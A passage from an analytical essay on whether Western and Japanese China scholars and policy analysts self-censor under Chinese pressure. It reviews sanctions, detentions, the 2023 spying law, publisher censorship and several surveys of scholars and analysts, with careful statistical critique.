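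MERICS rejected the accusation and kept publishing. China lifted the sanctions on members of parliament in 2025, but Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported in May that the restrictions on MERICS continued. By then, MERICS analysts had worked for four years without the access that analysts elsewhere could still lose. They had less reason to soften a report to keep a visa, although those who hoped to change employers might still have worried about getting one.

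In December 2022 China sanctioned Miles Yu, a Chinese-born historian who had advised the US State Department. He wrote in Hudson Institute's *Beijing makes list checks it twice* that the measures "amount to nothing", since he had no assets in China and had not felt safe going there since 2015. He concluded that Beijing wanted the publicity. Sanctions on people with nothing to lose in China can't change their behaviour much, so any effect has to come from other people reading about the sanctions.

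### Detentions

On 10 December 2018, Chinese state security officers detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Kovrig, a former diplomat, wrote on north-east Asia for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars. Spavor ran a business that arranged trips to North Korea. Nine days before the detentions, Canadian police had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. A Chinese court sentenced Spavor to 11 years for spying, but China released both men in September 2021, within hours of Meng's release.

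The timing of Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor's detention suggests that China took them to bargain with Canada, and that Kovrig's writing had little to do with it. More careful writing would not have protected him. The case could therefore frighten analysts out of travelling to China without giving them any reason to soften their work. In January 2019, more than 100 scholars and former diplomats wrote in an open letter to Xi that they would have to be more cautious about travelling to China. Kovrig has since spoken publicly at length about his treatment, which he calls psychological torture.

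Scholars who live in Japan have faced a longer series of detentions, and most of those detained have been Chinese citizens:

- Zhu Jianrong of Toyo Gakuen University disappeared on a trip to Shanghai in July 2013 and came back to Japan early in 2014. He was a regular television commentator and more sympathetic to Beijing than most.
- Yuan Keqin, a historian at Hokkaido University of Education, disappeared on a family visit in 2019. A court later gave him six years for espionage.
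- Nobu Iwatani, a Japanese historian at Hokkaido University, went to Beijing in September 2019 at the invitation of a Chinese state academy. The authorities held him for about two months and said that they had found secret material in his room. Some Japanese academics cancelled trips in response.
- Fan Yuntao of Asia University and Hu Shiyun of Kobe Gakuin University both went missing during visits to China in 2023. Their cases became public only in 2024.

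Zhu's detention fits poorly with the idea that Beijing simply rewards friends and punishes critics. State security officers may care more about whom a scholar meets and what documents he carries than about what he says on television. If so, writing favorably about China would offer little protection, and analysts would have less reason to do it.

The most recent case, still open, is that of Min Zin, a Myanmar-born American citizen who runs the think tank ISP-Myanmar. Chinese authorities detained him at the airport on 3 June 2026 while he was on his way to a workshop in Kunming, in south-western China, according to Times Higher Education's *Trump urged to raise detention of US scholar with Xi* (2026). He had a valid ten-year visa and had attended a conference in Shanghai the year before. China says it suspects him of espionage and endangering national security.

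Kurlantzick (2026), in *中国诱使一位美国学者参加会议随后将其逮捕* ("China lured an American scholar to a conference and then arrested him"), argues that the real reason for Min Zin's arrest is almost certainly his research, together with his past as a democracy activist. ISP-Myanmar has a China desk that publishes detailed work on Chinese investment in Myanmar and on Beijing's support for the military government there. If Kurlantzick is right, the arrest would be the clearest recent example of China jailing a foreigner for analysing its policy. But he infers the motive, and others are possible. Shi (2026), in *Beijing confirms arrest of US citizen Min Zin on espionage charges*, points out that Beijing confirmed the arrest on the day it announced a visit by Myanmar's president.

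Min Zin's colleagues have objected publicly to his detention. DVB's *ISP-Myanmar demands release of Min Zin following 100 days of detention* (2026) describes the institute's protest in September. More than 100 professors had already signed a letter of concern, which appears in Scholars at Risk's *Joint Statement of Concern for US Citizen & Academic Min Zin's Detention* (2026). However, according to IANS's *Wrongful detention of American scholar in China sparks grave concerns* (2026), an article in The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, warned that scholars might decide that criticising Beijing or speaking up for a colleague was too risky. The letter does not rule this out, because it does not show who declined to sign.

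The US government declared in August that China was holding Min Zin wrongfully. Chinese authorities told his wife on 2 December that they had moved him to a criminal detention centre, a sign that they intend to prosecute, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* (2026). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the courts and police follow the law and that there is no such thing as wrongful detention. China has also held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, since November 2024. He specialises in detecting North Korean nuclear tests, so his case is more relevant to scientists with security knowledge than to analysts of Chinese policy.

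### The 2023 spying law and the Mintz raid

Ordinary research can now look like espionage under Chinese law. In July 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law's definition of spying widened to include unclassified documents that bear on national interests, which the law does not define. A consultant's spreadsheet of suppliers or a scholar's copy of a local government circular might qualify. Officers can search suspects' belongings and devices and stop them from leaving the country. Foreigners deported under the law are barred from returning for ten years, which could cover the whole period in which a young scholar would establish a career.

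Analysts cannot find out in advance what Chinese law forbids, which makes it less reassuring when Chinese officials say that people who obey the law have nothing to fear.

The case that worried businesses most came before the revision. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients considering doing business with them, and detained five employees. The authorities did not explain the raid at first. In July Beijing's statistics bureau fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval. Mintz announced in March 2025 that China had released all five employees.

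The raid on Mintz can't have been an application of the new law, though the two are often cited together, and the fine was for breaching the rules on statistics. Mintz may have been targeted because it had looked into forced labour in Xinjiang, as press reports suggested, or only because it had neglected to get a permit that many firms neglected. Consultants who wanted to be safe had to avoid the subject and get the permit. Within about two months, police also questioned staff at the consultancy Bain and raided Capvision, a firm that puts investors in touch with industry experts. Foreign users were losing access to Chinese databases around the same time.

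All five detained Mintz employees were Chinese. Local staff, translators and interviewees face much of the danger in this kind of work, while the foreigners who sign the reports can often leave the country. A consultant who drops a line of inquiry after such a raid may be trying to keep a colleague from being detained, but the client still receives a less complete report.

### Institutions that gave way

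In August 2017 Cambridge University Press admitted that it had blocked access within China to 315 articles and book reviews in *The China Quarterly*, a leading journal in the field, at the request of a Chinese import agency. They covered subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre, Tibet, Taiwan and the Cultural Revolution. The publisher said it had complied to keep the rest of its catalogue available to Chinese readers. Academics protested, some threatened a boycott, and the publisher restored everything within days.

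This is a clear case of a Western institution censoring scholarship to protect its access to China, although nobody altered the articles and readers elsewhere could still find all 315. The censorship harmed Chinese readers and could have influenced authors who wanted to reach them. Three months later Springer Nature, a larger publisher, acknowledged that it too was blocking articles in China. It defended the decision by saying that the blocked articles made up less than one per cent of its content, and did not reverse it.

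In November 2017 the publisher Allen & Unwin postponed *Silent Invasion*, Clive Hamilton's book about Chinese influence in Australia, because it feared lawsuits from people acting for Beijing. Hamilton took the manuscript to another publisher, and the book appeared the following February. Publicity about the postponement probably helped sales.

Sheffield Hallam University in England provides the best evidence so far of an institution suppressing research. Laura Murphy, a professor there, studied Uyghur forced labour in the supply chains for solar panels, car parts and clothing. *Sheffield Hallam apologises to China scholar over publication ban* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that in late 2024 the university refused to publish one of her studies after Chinese security services pressured it. According to *Sheffield Hallam University, recognising its failure to protect academic freedom*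 (2025), a statement from Murphy's solicitors, Leigh Day, the university also banned her from further research on forced labour and at first denied the ban. Internal university documents contradicted the denial.

The university apologised and promised to protect her academic freedom. BUILA's *UK uni maintains China research pause not tied to "commercial interests"* reports that it still denied acting to protect its commercial interests and said China was not a large source of students. That may be true, and it would make the case more worrying, because a university without much Chinese income would have given in anyway. BBC's *China academic intimidation claim referred to counter-terrorism police* reports that South Yorkshire Police passed the intimidation claims to counter-terrorism officers.

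Murphy did not soften her work. When the university stopped it, she objected and took the dispute to the press. Her case fits Jennifer Ruth and Yu Xiao's 2019 complaint that administrators are more of a problem than academics.

### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

China rarely says why it has punished someone, so even well-informed observers can get the reason wrong, as The New York Times did with Link's ban.

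The cases also can't show how common punishment is, because nobody collects the cases in which critics went unpunished. Stone Fish had written that the Communist Party should not rule China and had called the camps in Xinjiang concentration camps, yet when he applied for a conference visa in 2019, he received it three days later and couldn't explain why. Jonathan Mirsky, a journalist whom China banned, called such bans "very rare" in ChinaFile's *Banned in China*. He wrote this after Chinese censors tore his article out of all 731 copies of a *Newsweek* issue on sale in the country. Link estimated that about a dozen China scholars could not work there in 2013, but thought the silence of everyone else did far more harm.

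Many of the targets, including Link and the Xinjiang contributors, grew bolder, and the Times kept investigating. This is some evidence that punishment does not deter the people punished. But Beijing tends to punish people who have already shown that they will take risks, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a cautious assistant professor would respond.

The record also overrepresents people who resist, because they often want to tell their story, while those who give in have good reason to say nothing. The two assistant professors who stayed silent after their consular interviews appear in the record only because they went to Link for advice, and he has kept their names secret. Millward heard that colleagues had withdrawn papers, but he named neither the colleagues nor the papers, so nobody can compare what they wrote with what they published. Even the Sheffield Hallam case depended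 on a researcher who was willing to fight and on documents that contradicted her employer. If Murphy had chosen another subject at the outset because she expected trouble, the university would have had no study to refuse and reporters would have had nothing to find.

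## What surveys of China scholars found

Unlike a list of cases, a survey can count the scholars to whom nothing happened. The largest survey of China scholars is still the one Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex ran in 2018 and reported in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*. Both sides of the argument can cite it, because most respondents had never had trouble with the Chinese authorities, but most also thought self-censorship was a problem in their field.

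### Who answered in 2018, and what had happened to them

Greitens and Truex set out to survey social scientists, including historians, who study China from outside the mainland. They collected names from the Association for Asian Studies, recent conference programmes, ten years of authors in *The China Quarterly*, the PhD-level China specialists at major think tanks, and a crowdsourced list of female China experts. This gave them 1,967 people in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong. They emailed everyone in May 2018 and had 562 complete responses by the end of June, a response rate of 28.6 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents worked in the United States, and about two-thirds were political scientists or historians. Greitens and Truex acknowledge that their method probably missed some early-career researchers.

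The questionnaire listed 13 kinds of repression and asked whether each had happened in the past ten years. The main results were:

- Archives had refused 21 per cent of all respondents, either at the door or when they asked for particular files. Among those who do archival research the figure was 26 per cent, and among historians 41 per cent.
- Someone had contacted a Chinese colleague or friend of 12 per cent of respondents about their research, which is a form of relational repression.
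- The authorities had "invited to tea" 51 people, or 9.1 per cent.
- Among those who were not Chinese citizens, 5.1 per cent had had difficulty getting a visa. Only six people reported the outright denial of a visa, but consulates often just never issue one, so the distinction means little.
- Twelve people (2.1 per cent) believed that China had blacklisted them, and another 14 weren't sure.
- Fourteen people (2.5 per cent) reported brief detention or physical intimidation. Greitens and Truex found no evidence that anyone detained had come to physical harm.

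The 9.1 per cent figure for "tea" covers very different events. Police took one researcher from a protest site to a station and questioned them for up to an hour and a half. Another met the local police for lunch or tea every three or four months to keep them up to date, as a condition of doing fieldwork there. Four men from the National Security Bureau visited a third and spent two friendly hours asking about friends, churchgoing and daily life while two of them took notes. The figure counts all three equally, though some were almost certainly more frightening than others.

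Respondents with visa trouble were more likely than others to study ethnic minorities, religion or human rights. But some worked on the environment or gender, and many scholars of religion or human rights reported no trouble. Scholars could not have predicted a project's risk from its topic alone, which is the kind of uncertainty Perry Link described. Greitens and Truex also asked when incidents had happened, and found little sign that they had become more common since Xi Jinping took power in 2012. Only refusals of archival material had clearly increased. Most other incidents were too rare to show a trend, though many respondents wrote that conditions were getting worse.

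The paper's breakdown by discipline lists only 2.6 per cent of historians as having been unable to get into an archive, which is hard to reconcile with the 41 per cent above. The figures for the other disciplines add up to the total for the whole sample only if the historians' figure is about 26 per cent, so the decimal point is almost certainly misplaced.

### More worry than trouble

About two-thirds of respondents thought their research was sensitive, with 53 per cent calling it somewhat sensitive and 14 per cent very sensitive. But 68 per cent had never had a direct indication of this from the Chinese government, and 57 per cent had experienced none of the 13 kinds of repression the survey asked about.

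Scholars may overestimate the danger, as James Millward thought, or they may have learned of it from hints. One respondent who was refused nineteenth-century records could not tell whether the archivists disliked the topic, distrusted foreigners or just didn't want the extra work. Some of those who had met no trouble may also have avoided it by being careful. The survey can't separate these explanations because it recorded what scholars believed about their research and had no independent measure of how sensitive Chinese officials considered it.

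Many scholars had changed how they worked at some point in their careers:

- 48.9 per cent had described a project in different words while in China.
- 23.7 per cent had shifted a project's focus to something less sensitive.
- 15.5 per cent had decided not to pursue a project because it was sensitive.
- 1.6 per cent had published anonymously.

The first figure is the most likely to mislead, because it concerns what scholars told people in China about their projects, not what they published. Shifting or dropping a project matters more to readers, because it leaves gaps in what the field knows. But the survey didn't ask whether scholars who did so were worried about a visa, an interviewee's safety or wasting a year on research that officials would block.

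Junior scholars were more cautious. Thirty-eight per cent of graduate students had shifted a project's focus, compared with about 20 per cent of full professors, even though the students had had much less time to do so. The figure for graduate students is imprecise because there were only 42 of them. Chinese citizens were also more likely than others to have shifted focus, at 35 per cent compared with 22 per cent.

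Greitens and Truex then asked whether "self-censorship is a problem in the China field". They give the share who agreed as 68 per cent in their introduction and 70 per cent in their results. The second figure is probably right, since they also report that 22 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent disagreed. These answers are opinions about colleagues, which a scholar could form by reading newspaper stories about self-censorship. Several respondents who answered the question added that they did not self-censor.

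Few respondents thought Chinese pressure was the main influence on their work. When asked what affected their research and publications, 20 per cent of respondents, more than 100 people, called political pressure from China very important, compared with 35 per cent for funding and 41 per cent for the demands of their discipline, such as tenure and promotion. This counts against the idea that fear of Beijing dominates the field. But the pressures aren't independent. A young political scientist who needs interviews in China to finish a book, and needs the book to get tenure, might describe worry about losing a visa as career pressure.

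### How quickly the results went out of date

Truex wrote in 2024 that the survey's "shelf life" had been cut short. The Covid-19 outbreak stopped research travel in 2020, and China's quarantine rules kept most foreign researchers out through 2022. By the time they could return, China had new rules on data and national security, and relations with the United States were much worse. Truex didn't know whether the 2018 findings still held and thought scholars would have to test the limits again.

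Truex expected the quality of research to fall. A dissertation that might once have used 100 interviews with officials might now have to use a couple of dozen. He suggested that scholars applying for jobs or tenure should be able to submit "hardship statements" explaining how conditions in China had slowed their work, and that journal editors should stop holding them to impossible standards. These proposals deal with loss of access, which can weaken research even when scholars don't censor themselves. Truex also said that colleagues who worried about upsetting either government with their results were probably in the wrong field.

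In December 2020 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations sent a questionnaire to 125 American organisations working on China's foreign relations and security, and 82 replied. Seventeen of the 82 mentioned difficulty getting visas or permission to go to China, and 17 mentioned a lack of data and Chinese sources (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021, *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China*). Thirteen said that fear for their staff's safety deterred travel, and several named the detention of Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. In 2018 Greitens and Truex had found no regular use of long-term detention against foreign scholars, but they noted before publication that the Kovrig and Spavor case might mark a change.

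The organisations were relying more on what the Chinese government puts online. Berris and colleagues warn that these documents are only a subset and show the government in a good light. One respondent, however, thought that analysts who treated a few Chinese documents as the whole of Beijing's plans had exaggerated the threat from China. Losing access can therefore make judgments harsher or kinder, depending on which documents analysts pick and how literally they read them.

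### Japan in 2025

The best recent numbers come from Japan. In March 2025 Ito and colleagues translated much of the 2018 questionnaire into Japanese, added their own questions, and sent it to 624 researchers in the humanities and social sciences. Fifty invitations bounced, and 362 of the 574 people who received one gave usable answers, a response rate of 63.1 per cent.

Over the previous ten years, 27.1 per cent of respondents had faced at least one obstacle in their research. The most common was the authorities approaching a Chinese acquaintance (7.7 per cent), followed by being refused archival material (7.5 per cent) and having interviews cancelled (6.6 per cent). Separately, 21.8 per cent had been censored or given instructions when presenting or publishing in China.

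Someone connected with the Chinese government or Communist Party had directly told 11.3 per cent of respondents that their research was politically sensitive. Some of these warnings reached people in Japan. One scholar received a message through a mutual acquaintance from a Chinese embassy official the scholar had known for decades. The official was disappointed, having expected the scholar to contribute to friendship between the two countries.

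A quarter of respondents (24.9 per cent) had avoided naming Chinese collaborators or sources in their publications. Fewer had used different wording to describe their research (16.6 per cent), changed its focus or methods (13.8 per cent), or abandoned a project or publication because it was sensitive (10.5 per cent). Leaving out a collaborator's name protects that person and usually withholds little that the reader needs, though it makes the work harder to check.

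Ito and colleagues found that scholars who had already met an obstacle were much more likely to take precautions, and no other predictor was as strong. They interpret this as evidence that repression makes scholars more cautious. That's plausible, but scholars who choose riskier subjects would both meet more obstacles and take more care, and a survey done at one time can't show whether the obstacles or the precautions came first.

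Ito and colleagues also asked about the detentions of scholars based in Japan. About 32 per cent of respondents said the detentions had influenced their choice of topic to at least some degree, 29 per cent their methods, and 27 per cent where or how they published. Only about 3 per cent reported being detained, even briefly, or physically threatened themselves. This is the clearest evidence in any of the surveys that punishing a few people changes the behaviour of many others. It doesn't show that their conclusions changed, and a scholar who switched from interviewing people in China to using documents would also count as influenced.

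Of the respondents who supervise graduate students, 43.2 per cent had encouraged them to take political sensitivity into account or to reconsider a topic because of it. The share was 58.3 per cent in sociology and anthropology, 55.6 per cent in politics and law, and 24.1 per cent in literature. Some supervisors adjusted their advice according to whether a Chinese student planned to return to China, which is hard to criticise. But a student who chooses a safer topic may work on it for decades, and a survey that asks scholars whether they have dropped a project would not count that choice.

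### Comparing the two

| | Western countries and Hong Kong, 2018 | Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who received the survey | 1,967 | 574 |
| Usable responses | 562 (28.6%) | 362 (63.1%) |
| Met at least one obstacle in ten years | about 43% | 27.1% |
| Chinese contact approached | 12% | 7.7% |
| Refused an archive or archival material | 21% | 7.5% |
| Notes or devices confiscated | 2.4% | 2.8% |
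| Brief detention or physical threat | 2.5% | 3% |
| Publication censored in China | 18% | 14.4% |
| Described research in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Made a project less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Dropped a project | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Weighed sensitivity when advising students | not asked | 43.2% of supervisors |

Most of the Japanese figures are lower, but that doesn't mean China treats scholars from Japan more gently. Nearly half of the Japanese sample worked in literature, philosophy or history, and one in seven studied the tenth century or earlier. Few officials care about foreign research on subjects such as Tang poetry. Only 35.1 per cent of respondents had been to mainland China for research since January 2020, so most had given the authorities there no chance to stop, question or refuse them for half of the ten years covered. The 2018 survey also asked a different question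 about language. It asked about the language scholars used in China, while the Japanese survey asked about wording more generally.

Confiscation and detention, the rarest and most serious incidents, were reported at about the same rate in the two surveys, but both surveys had so few cases that a real difference could easily go undetected.

Ito and colleagues give another reason for caution, which appears to be a mistake. They write that approximately half of the 2018 respondents were Chinese citizens. The breakdown in the earlier paper implies a far smaller share. In that sample, 34.7 per cent of Chinese citizens had shifted a project's focus, against 22.1 per cent of everyone else, and the figure for the whole sample was 23.7 per cent. If *p* is the proportion of Chinese citizens, then

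34.7*p* + 22.1(1 − *p*) = 23.7

which gives *p* = 0.127, or about one in eight. Doing the same with the figures for rewording a project gives 0.129, and with those for archive refusals 0.126. About 70 of the 562 respondents were therefore Chinese citizens. If half had been, the average for shifting focus would have been above 28 per cent.

The difference matters because Chinese citizens worry less about visas and have other things to fear, such as harm to their families. The 2018 results mainly describe foreigners, but anyone who believed the higher figure might dismiss them as mainly about Chinese scholars abroad.

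### Two British surveys

In October 2020, Prelec, Furstenberg and colleagues surveyed academics at British universities about foreign influence in general for *Is academic freedom at risk from internationalisation?* (2022). They used software to collect addresses from the websites of 94 universities and wrote to 25,000 staff in the social sciences and humanities. About 1,500 (roughly 6 per cent) answered, and only 69 of those specialised in China.

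Among the China specialists, 41 per cent had censored themselves when teaching students from autocratic states, twice the rate for all respondents. But the rate was almost as high among specialists on Africa (39 per cent) and not much lower among specialists on Europe (33 per cent). Much of this caution may come from having foreign students in the room, whatever country the teacher studies. The China specialists were also no more worried than other academics about their freedom to choose what to teach.

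Prelec and colleagues argue that the number and spread of responses suggest a representative sample. The number is weak evidence, because even a large sample can be skewed if people who worry about academic freedom are more likely to respond. Two of the researchers disclose that they belong to a group that campaigns for a code of conduct to protect academic freedom.

The second survey was smaller but got much more attention. UK-China Transparency, a charity that investigates ties between the two countries, circulated a questionnaire among China scholars at British universities in 2024. It published its report, *Cold Crisis*, in August 2025. JURIST's *Report reveals Chinese influence on UK schools and students* (2025) describes an anonymous survey of 50 academics. Neither JURIST nor the British newspapers report how many people received the questionnaire.

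Some of the accounts are alarming. According to The Guardian's *UK academics studying topics sensitive to China face harassment, survey finds* (2025), a visiting scholar from China whispered "we're watching you" to one academic, who later stopped teaching. Another respondent had heard from Chinese students that the police in China had asked them to spy on campus events. The percentages are more mixed:

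- 64 per cent thought that dependence on Chinese students' fees affected how much administrators valued relations with the Chinese government, and 16 per cent disagreed.
- 22 per cent said a manager or administrator had told them that relations with China were a factor in decisions, while 52 per cent said they were not a factor.
- 38 per cent thought such concerns made original research on sensitive issues harder, and 46 per cent did not.

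The survey had 50 respondents, so the last comparison is between 19 people and 23. Times Higher Education's *China's campus repression being 'partially replicated' in UK* (2025) also reports that 58 per cent thought working on sensitive topics made visas harder to get or keep. That is more than ten times the share who reported having had visa trouble in the 2018 survey. The questions differed, and conditions had worsened in between, but the contrast fits the gap Greitens and Truex found between worry and experience. Among respondents who taught Chinese students, 11 per cent, or about four people, had altered their teaching to avoid tension or silence in class.

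The survey is most useful as a collection of testimony, because an organisation known for exposing Chinese influence is likely to hear from people with experiences of it to report. It did publish dissenting views, including one respondent's concern that a "strongly anti-Chinese stance" could stifle those who wanted to discuss nuance.

### What non-respondents could change

More than 70 per cent of the people invited to take part in 2018 did not complete the survey. Their experiences are unknown, so the reported rates may not hold for everyone invited. For example, 51 people, or 9.1 per cent of the 562 who answered, said the Chinese authorities had "taken them for tea", meaning an informal interrogation. If none of the other 1,405 had experienced this, the rate among all 1,967 would be only 2.6 per cent.

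More generally, if a share *r* of those invited respond, and a share *p* of respondents and *q* of non-respondents have had the experience, the overall rate is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Here *r* is 0.286 and *p* is 9.1 per cent. The overall rate would be 5.8 per cent if the experience was half as common among non-respondents as among respondents, and 15.6 per cent if it was twice as common.

The results could err in either direction. Scholars whom the police have questioned have more to report and may be keener to answer. But those who are frightened, or who have parents in China, might not want to describe an encounter with the security services in an online form, especially since each invitation in 2018 contained a link that identified the recipient. Some scholars did not respond because university spam filters blocked the emails.

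Scholars who had run into trouble with China may have been more likely to answer the survey. Twelve respondents believed they were blacklisted. If such scholars answered at the same rate as everyone else, there would be about 42 of them among all the people surveyed, but Link estimated in 2013 that about a dozen scholars were blacklisted. The blacklist may have grown over the next five years, or some respondents may have been wrong about their status, since China seldom tells anyone they are blacklisted. It is also possible that most of the blacklisted scholars took part.

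Non-response also weakens the comparison with Japan. If none of the non-respondents had met an obstacle, the rate among everyone invited would be about 12 per cent in the 2018 survey and 17 per cent in the Japanese one, so the Japanese rate would be higher. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that Japan's lower headline figure could come partly from a higher response rate.

The surveys also left out people who had given up on studying China. A doctoral student who chose to study another country, or a scholar who lost access and moved to another field, would probably not have been on either list, and a higher response rate would not have added anyone missing from the lists.

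### Why no survey measures changed conclusions

None of these surveys can show how many scholars have softened a finding. Greitens and Truex asked about rewording, shifting, dropping and publishing anonymously, and the Japanese survey had similar questions, but neither included a question about changing a conclusion. Greitens and Truex say that their data can't show how common the different kinds of self-censorship are.

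The British survey of 2020 came closest. It asked respondents whether they had ever self-censored when reporting fieldwork findings. Of the 69 China specialists, 22 per cent (about 15 people) said yes, compared with 14 per cent of all academics, but the difference between China specialists and others was not statistically significant. Because the group was so small, the true figure for China specialists could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 32 per cent. The question also did not define self-censorship, so respondents could have answered yes whether they had removed a village's name to protect a farmer or buried their main result.

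Asking scholars more directly whether they had changed a finding might not help much. They regard doing so as a serious breach of professional ethics, so those who had done it would have good reason to deny it, even to themselves. Thornton's *Afterword* describes a 2021 report for the British Association for Chinese Studies on the effects of Hong Kong's national security law. None of the academics interviewed said they censored themselves, but more than half then described incidents in which they had.

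People are more willing to talk about self-censorship in general. In a survey of academics in Europe by Index on Censorship (2023), 20 per cent brought it up without being asked, and several mentioned fear of losing research visas or funding. This shows that academics worry about it, but those who see "widespread self-censorship" among colleagues may be describing the same few people. Greitens and Truex noticed this problem in their own data. A third of their respondents knew someone who had dropped a project, twice the share who had done so themselves, and several could have been thinking of the same person.

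A questionnaire can't measure softening because it can't show what a scholar would have written without the pressure. Dropped projects are easier to count, but their effect on the field's overall judgement of China may be small. Suppose that 100 scholars each plan ten projects over a career, and that 600 of the 1,000 would be critical of China. If 16 scholars each drop one critical project, roughly the 2018 rate, then 584 of the remaining 984 are critical, and the critical share falls from 60 per cent to a little over 59.

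The loss would be serious if the dropped projects were concentrated on one subject. If all 16 were among 40 planned on Xinjiang, for example, readers would lose two-fifths of the planned research on it. The surveys don't break down dropped projects by topic, so they can't show whether such gaps exist. Caution does vary by discipline, with 27.9 per cent of anthropologists having dropped a project, compared with 8.2 per cent of historians.

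### Very few think-tank staff

These surveys provide even less information about policy analysts. Only 37 of the 562 respondents in 2018 worked at think tanks or other non-profit organisations. Their response rate was fairly high, at 39 per cent, but Greitens and Truex had invited only 95 of them. The breakdowns are by discipline, sex, citizenship and academic rank, with no separate results for think-tank staff.

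The 37 think-tank respondents are too few to support strong conclusions. If none of them had reported a given experience, the true rate among think-tank analysts could still be as high as 8 per cent. The sampling list also included only PhD-level scholars at major think tanks, which leaves out many of the people who write policy briefs, as well as consultants and journalists.

In Japan, 8 per cent of respondents, about 29 people, worked at research institutes or think tanks. Ito and colleagues found that this group reported somewhat more risk than university scholars, perhaps because Chinese authorities take more interest in work that could affect policy. The group is small, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that university figures apply to think tanks.

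The National Committee's 2020 survey included 27 think tanks and is the only one of these surveys in which think tanks made up a large share of the respondents. But it gathered one reply from each organisation, and a director may know about visa delays but is less likely to know when a junior colleague self-censors. The one survey experiment on Washington's China professionals examined domestic pressure, so nobody has yet asked a large sample of Western policy analysts what they have held back for fear of Beijing.

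## Pressure in the other direction in Washington

Analysts who work in Washington can suffer for sounding too soft on China as well as for offending Beijing. Fear of seeming soft would make their published judgments harsher, so a fair test of whether analysts soften their judgments has to allow for pressure in both directions.

Suppose two analysts privately rate the threat from China at 5 out of 10. One needs visas and writes as if it were 4. The other hopes for a government job in Washington and writes as if it were 7. The obvious way to look for self-censorship, comparing analysts who need access with analysts who don't, would attribute the whole three-point gap to Beijing, although two of those points come from Washington. The two pressures could also cancel out in one person, so a moderate article doesn't prove that its author felt no pressure.

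### An experiment with names

In March 2023 the columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *Washington has succumbed to dangerous groupthink on China*, compared a congressional hearing on China to the 1950s. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) examines whether he was right. Michael Cerny is a doctoral student at Harvard, and Rory Truex co-wrote the 2018 survey of scholars. The study has circulated as a draft since December 2024. Rutgers University's *Under Pressure* (2026) lists a talk on it that Truex was due to give in March 2026, with an abstract nearly identical to the draft's.

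Cerny and Truex collected 7,841 working email addresses from the websites of 102 American think tanks and non-governmental organisations. They emailed each person up to three times between August and October 2023, and 495 people (6.3 per cent) took the survey. Two-thirds of respondents worked at think tanks or similar organisations, 43 per cent had government experience, and 27 per cent had expertise on East Asia. The 2018 survey had reached very few think-tank staff.

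The survey randomly assigned people to two groups. One group read that their answers were anonymous, while the other had to type in their names and read that researchers at Princeton and the Carter Center, a non-profit founded by former president Jimmy Carter, could see their answers. Everyone then rated China on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), said how much they saw it as an enemy, and answered questions about policy. Cerny and Truex combined the policy answers into an index of confrontation.

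Cerny and Truex were looking for preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for hiding one's real view and stating an acceptable one. If many analysts privately doubted the tough line, those who had signed their names should have sounded tougher on average than those who had not. Their two preregistered hypotheses were that pressure to conform would lead foreign policy professionals to overstate their support for containing China, and that junior people would feel that pressure more.

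The experiment gave little support to either hypothesis. Across the whole sample, naming respondents made no clear difference on most measures. The closest to an exception was the "enemy" question, on which named respondents scored 0.268 points higher. The draft prints the 95 per cent confidence interval as −0.036 to 0.500, which includes zero. But 0.268 is the midpoint only if the lower limit is +0.036, so the minus sign is probably a misprint and the result is barely statistically significant. Even then, with three main outcomes, the chance of at least one result this strong arising by luck is up to about 7 per cent.

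Junior respondents didn't change their answers detectably when named, but senior respondents rated China about five points colder and more often as an enemy, the reverse of what the second hypothesis predicted. Cerny and Truex suggest that young people who dislike the tough line may not enter the field.

The survey ended by asking whether respondents or their colleagues had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views on US policy towards China. Of the 495 respondents, 108 (21.8 per cent) said yes, 353 said no and 34 declined to answer. Among the 108, those who had given their names took a harder line than those who had not. They leaned further towards calling China an enemy, containing it quickly and defending Taiwan, by roughly a quarter to half a point on five-point scales.

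### Why the finding about pressured analysts is weak

The 108 people were split into two groups of about 54. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, the margin of error on a difference between groups of that size is about 0.38 points, so a half-point difference would stand out from chance but a quarter-point difference would not. Cerny and Truex call these subgroup results exploratory. They report effects for 14 overlapping subgroups on three outcomes, and about two of those 42 estimates would look significant by luck. The pressured group stands out because several of its answers moved the same way, but those answers aren't separate confirmations, since people who want to contain China also tend to call it a threat.

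A more serious problem is that respondents were asked about pressure after they had been assigned to answer by name or anonymously. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but the people who admit to pressure under their own names may differ from those who admit to it anonymously. An analyst who doubts the tough line on China might report pressure only anonymously. The named respondents who still reported it would then be more hawkish, and the pattern would appear even if nobody had changed an answer about policy.

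People also dropped out of the two groups at different rates. The anonymous group had 273 members, leaving 222 in the named group. If the groups began at equal size, asking for a name drove away nearly a fifth of the people who would otherwise have finished. That may be a sign of caution, though many people dislike putting their names on any survey.

Cerny and Truex found that people with warmer views of China were more likely to leave. This could easily make the measured effects too large, though they argue that it should make them too small. Suppose 80 of every 100 analysts score 5 on a ten-point scale of toughness and the other 20 score 2, for an average of 4.4. If naming changes nobody's answer but the 20 low scorers leave, the named group averages 5.0, and analysts appear to have toughened their views. The measured effect would be too small only if the people who left would have sounded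 tougher under their own names than those who stayed. Statistical adjustment can match the groups on age or party but not on their earlier opinions of China, because the survey asked about China only after the naming.

The sample included just 31 Republicans, or 56 counting those who lean Republican. About 17 per cent of Republicans reported pressure, compared with 24 per cent of Democrats and 27 per cent of independents. If the 56 are typical, tripling the Republican share of the sample would lower the overall figure of 21.8 per cent by only one or two percentage points. The low response rate matters more, as it did in the surveys of scholars, because the 108 people who reported pressure are only 1.4 per cent of everyone contacted.

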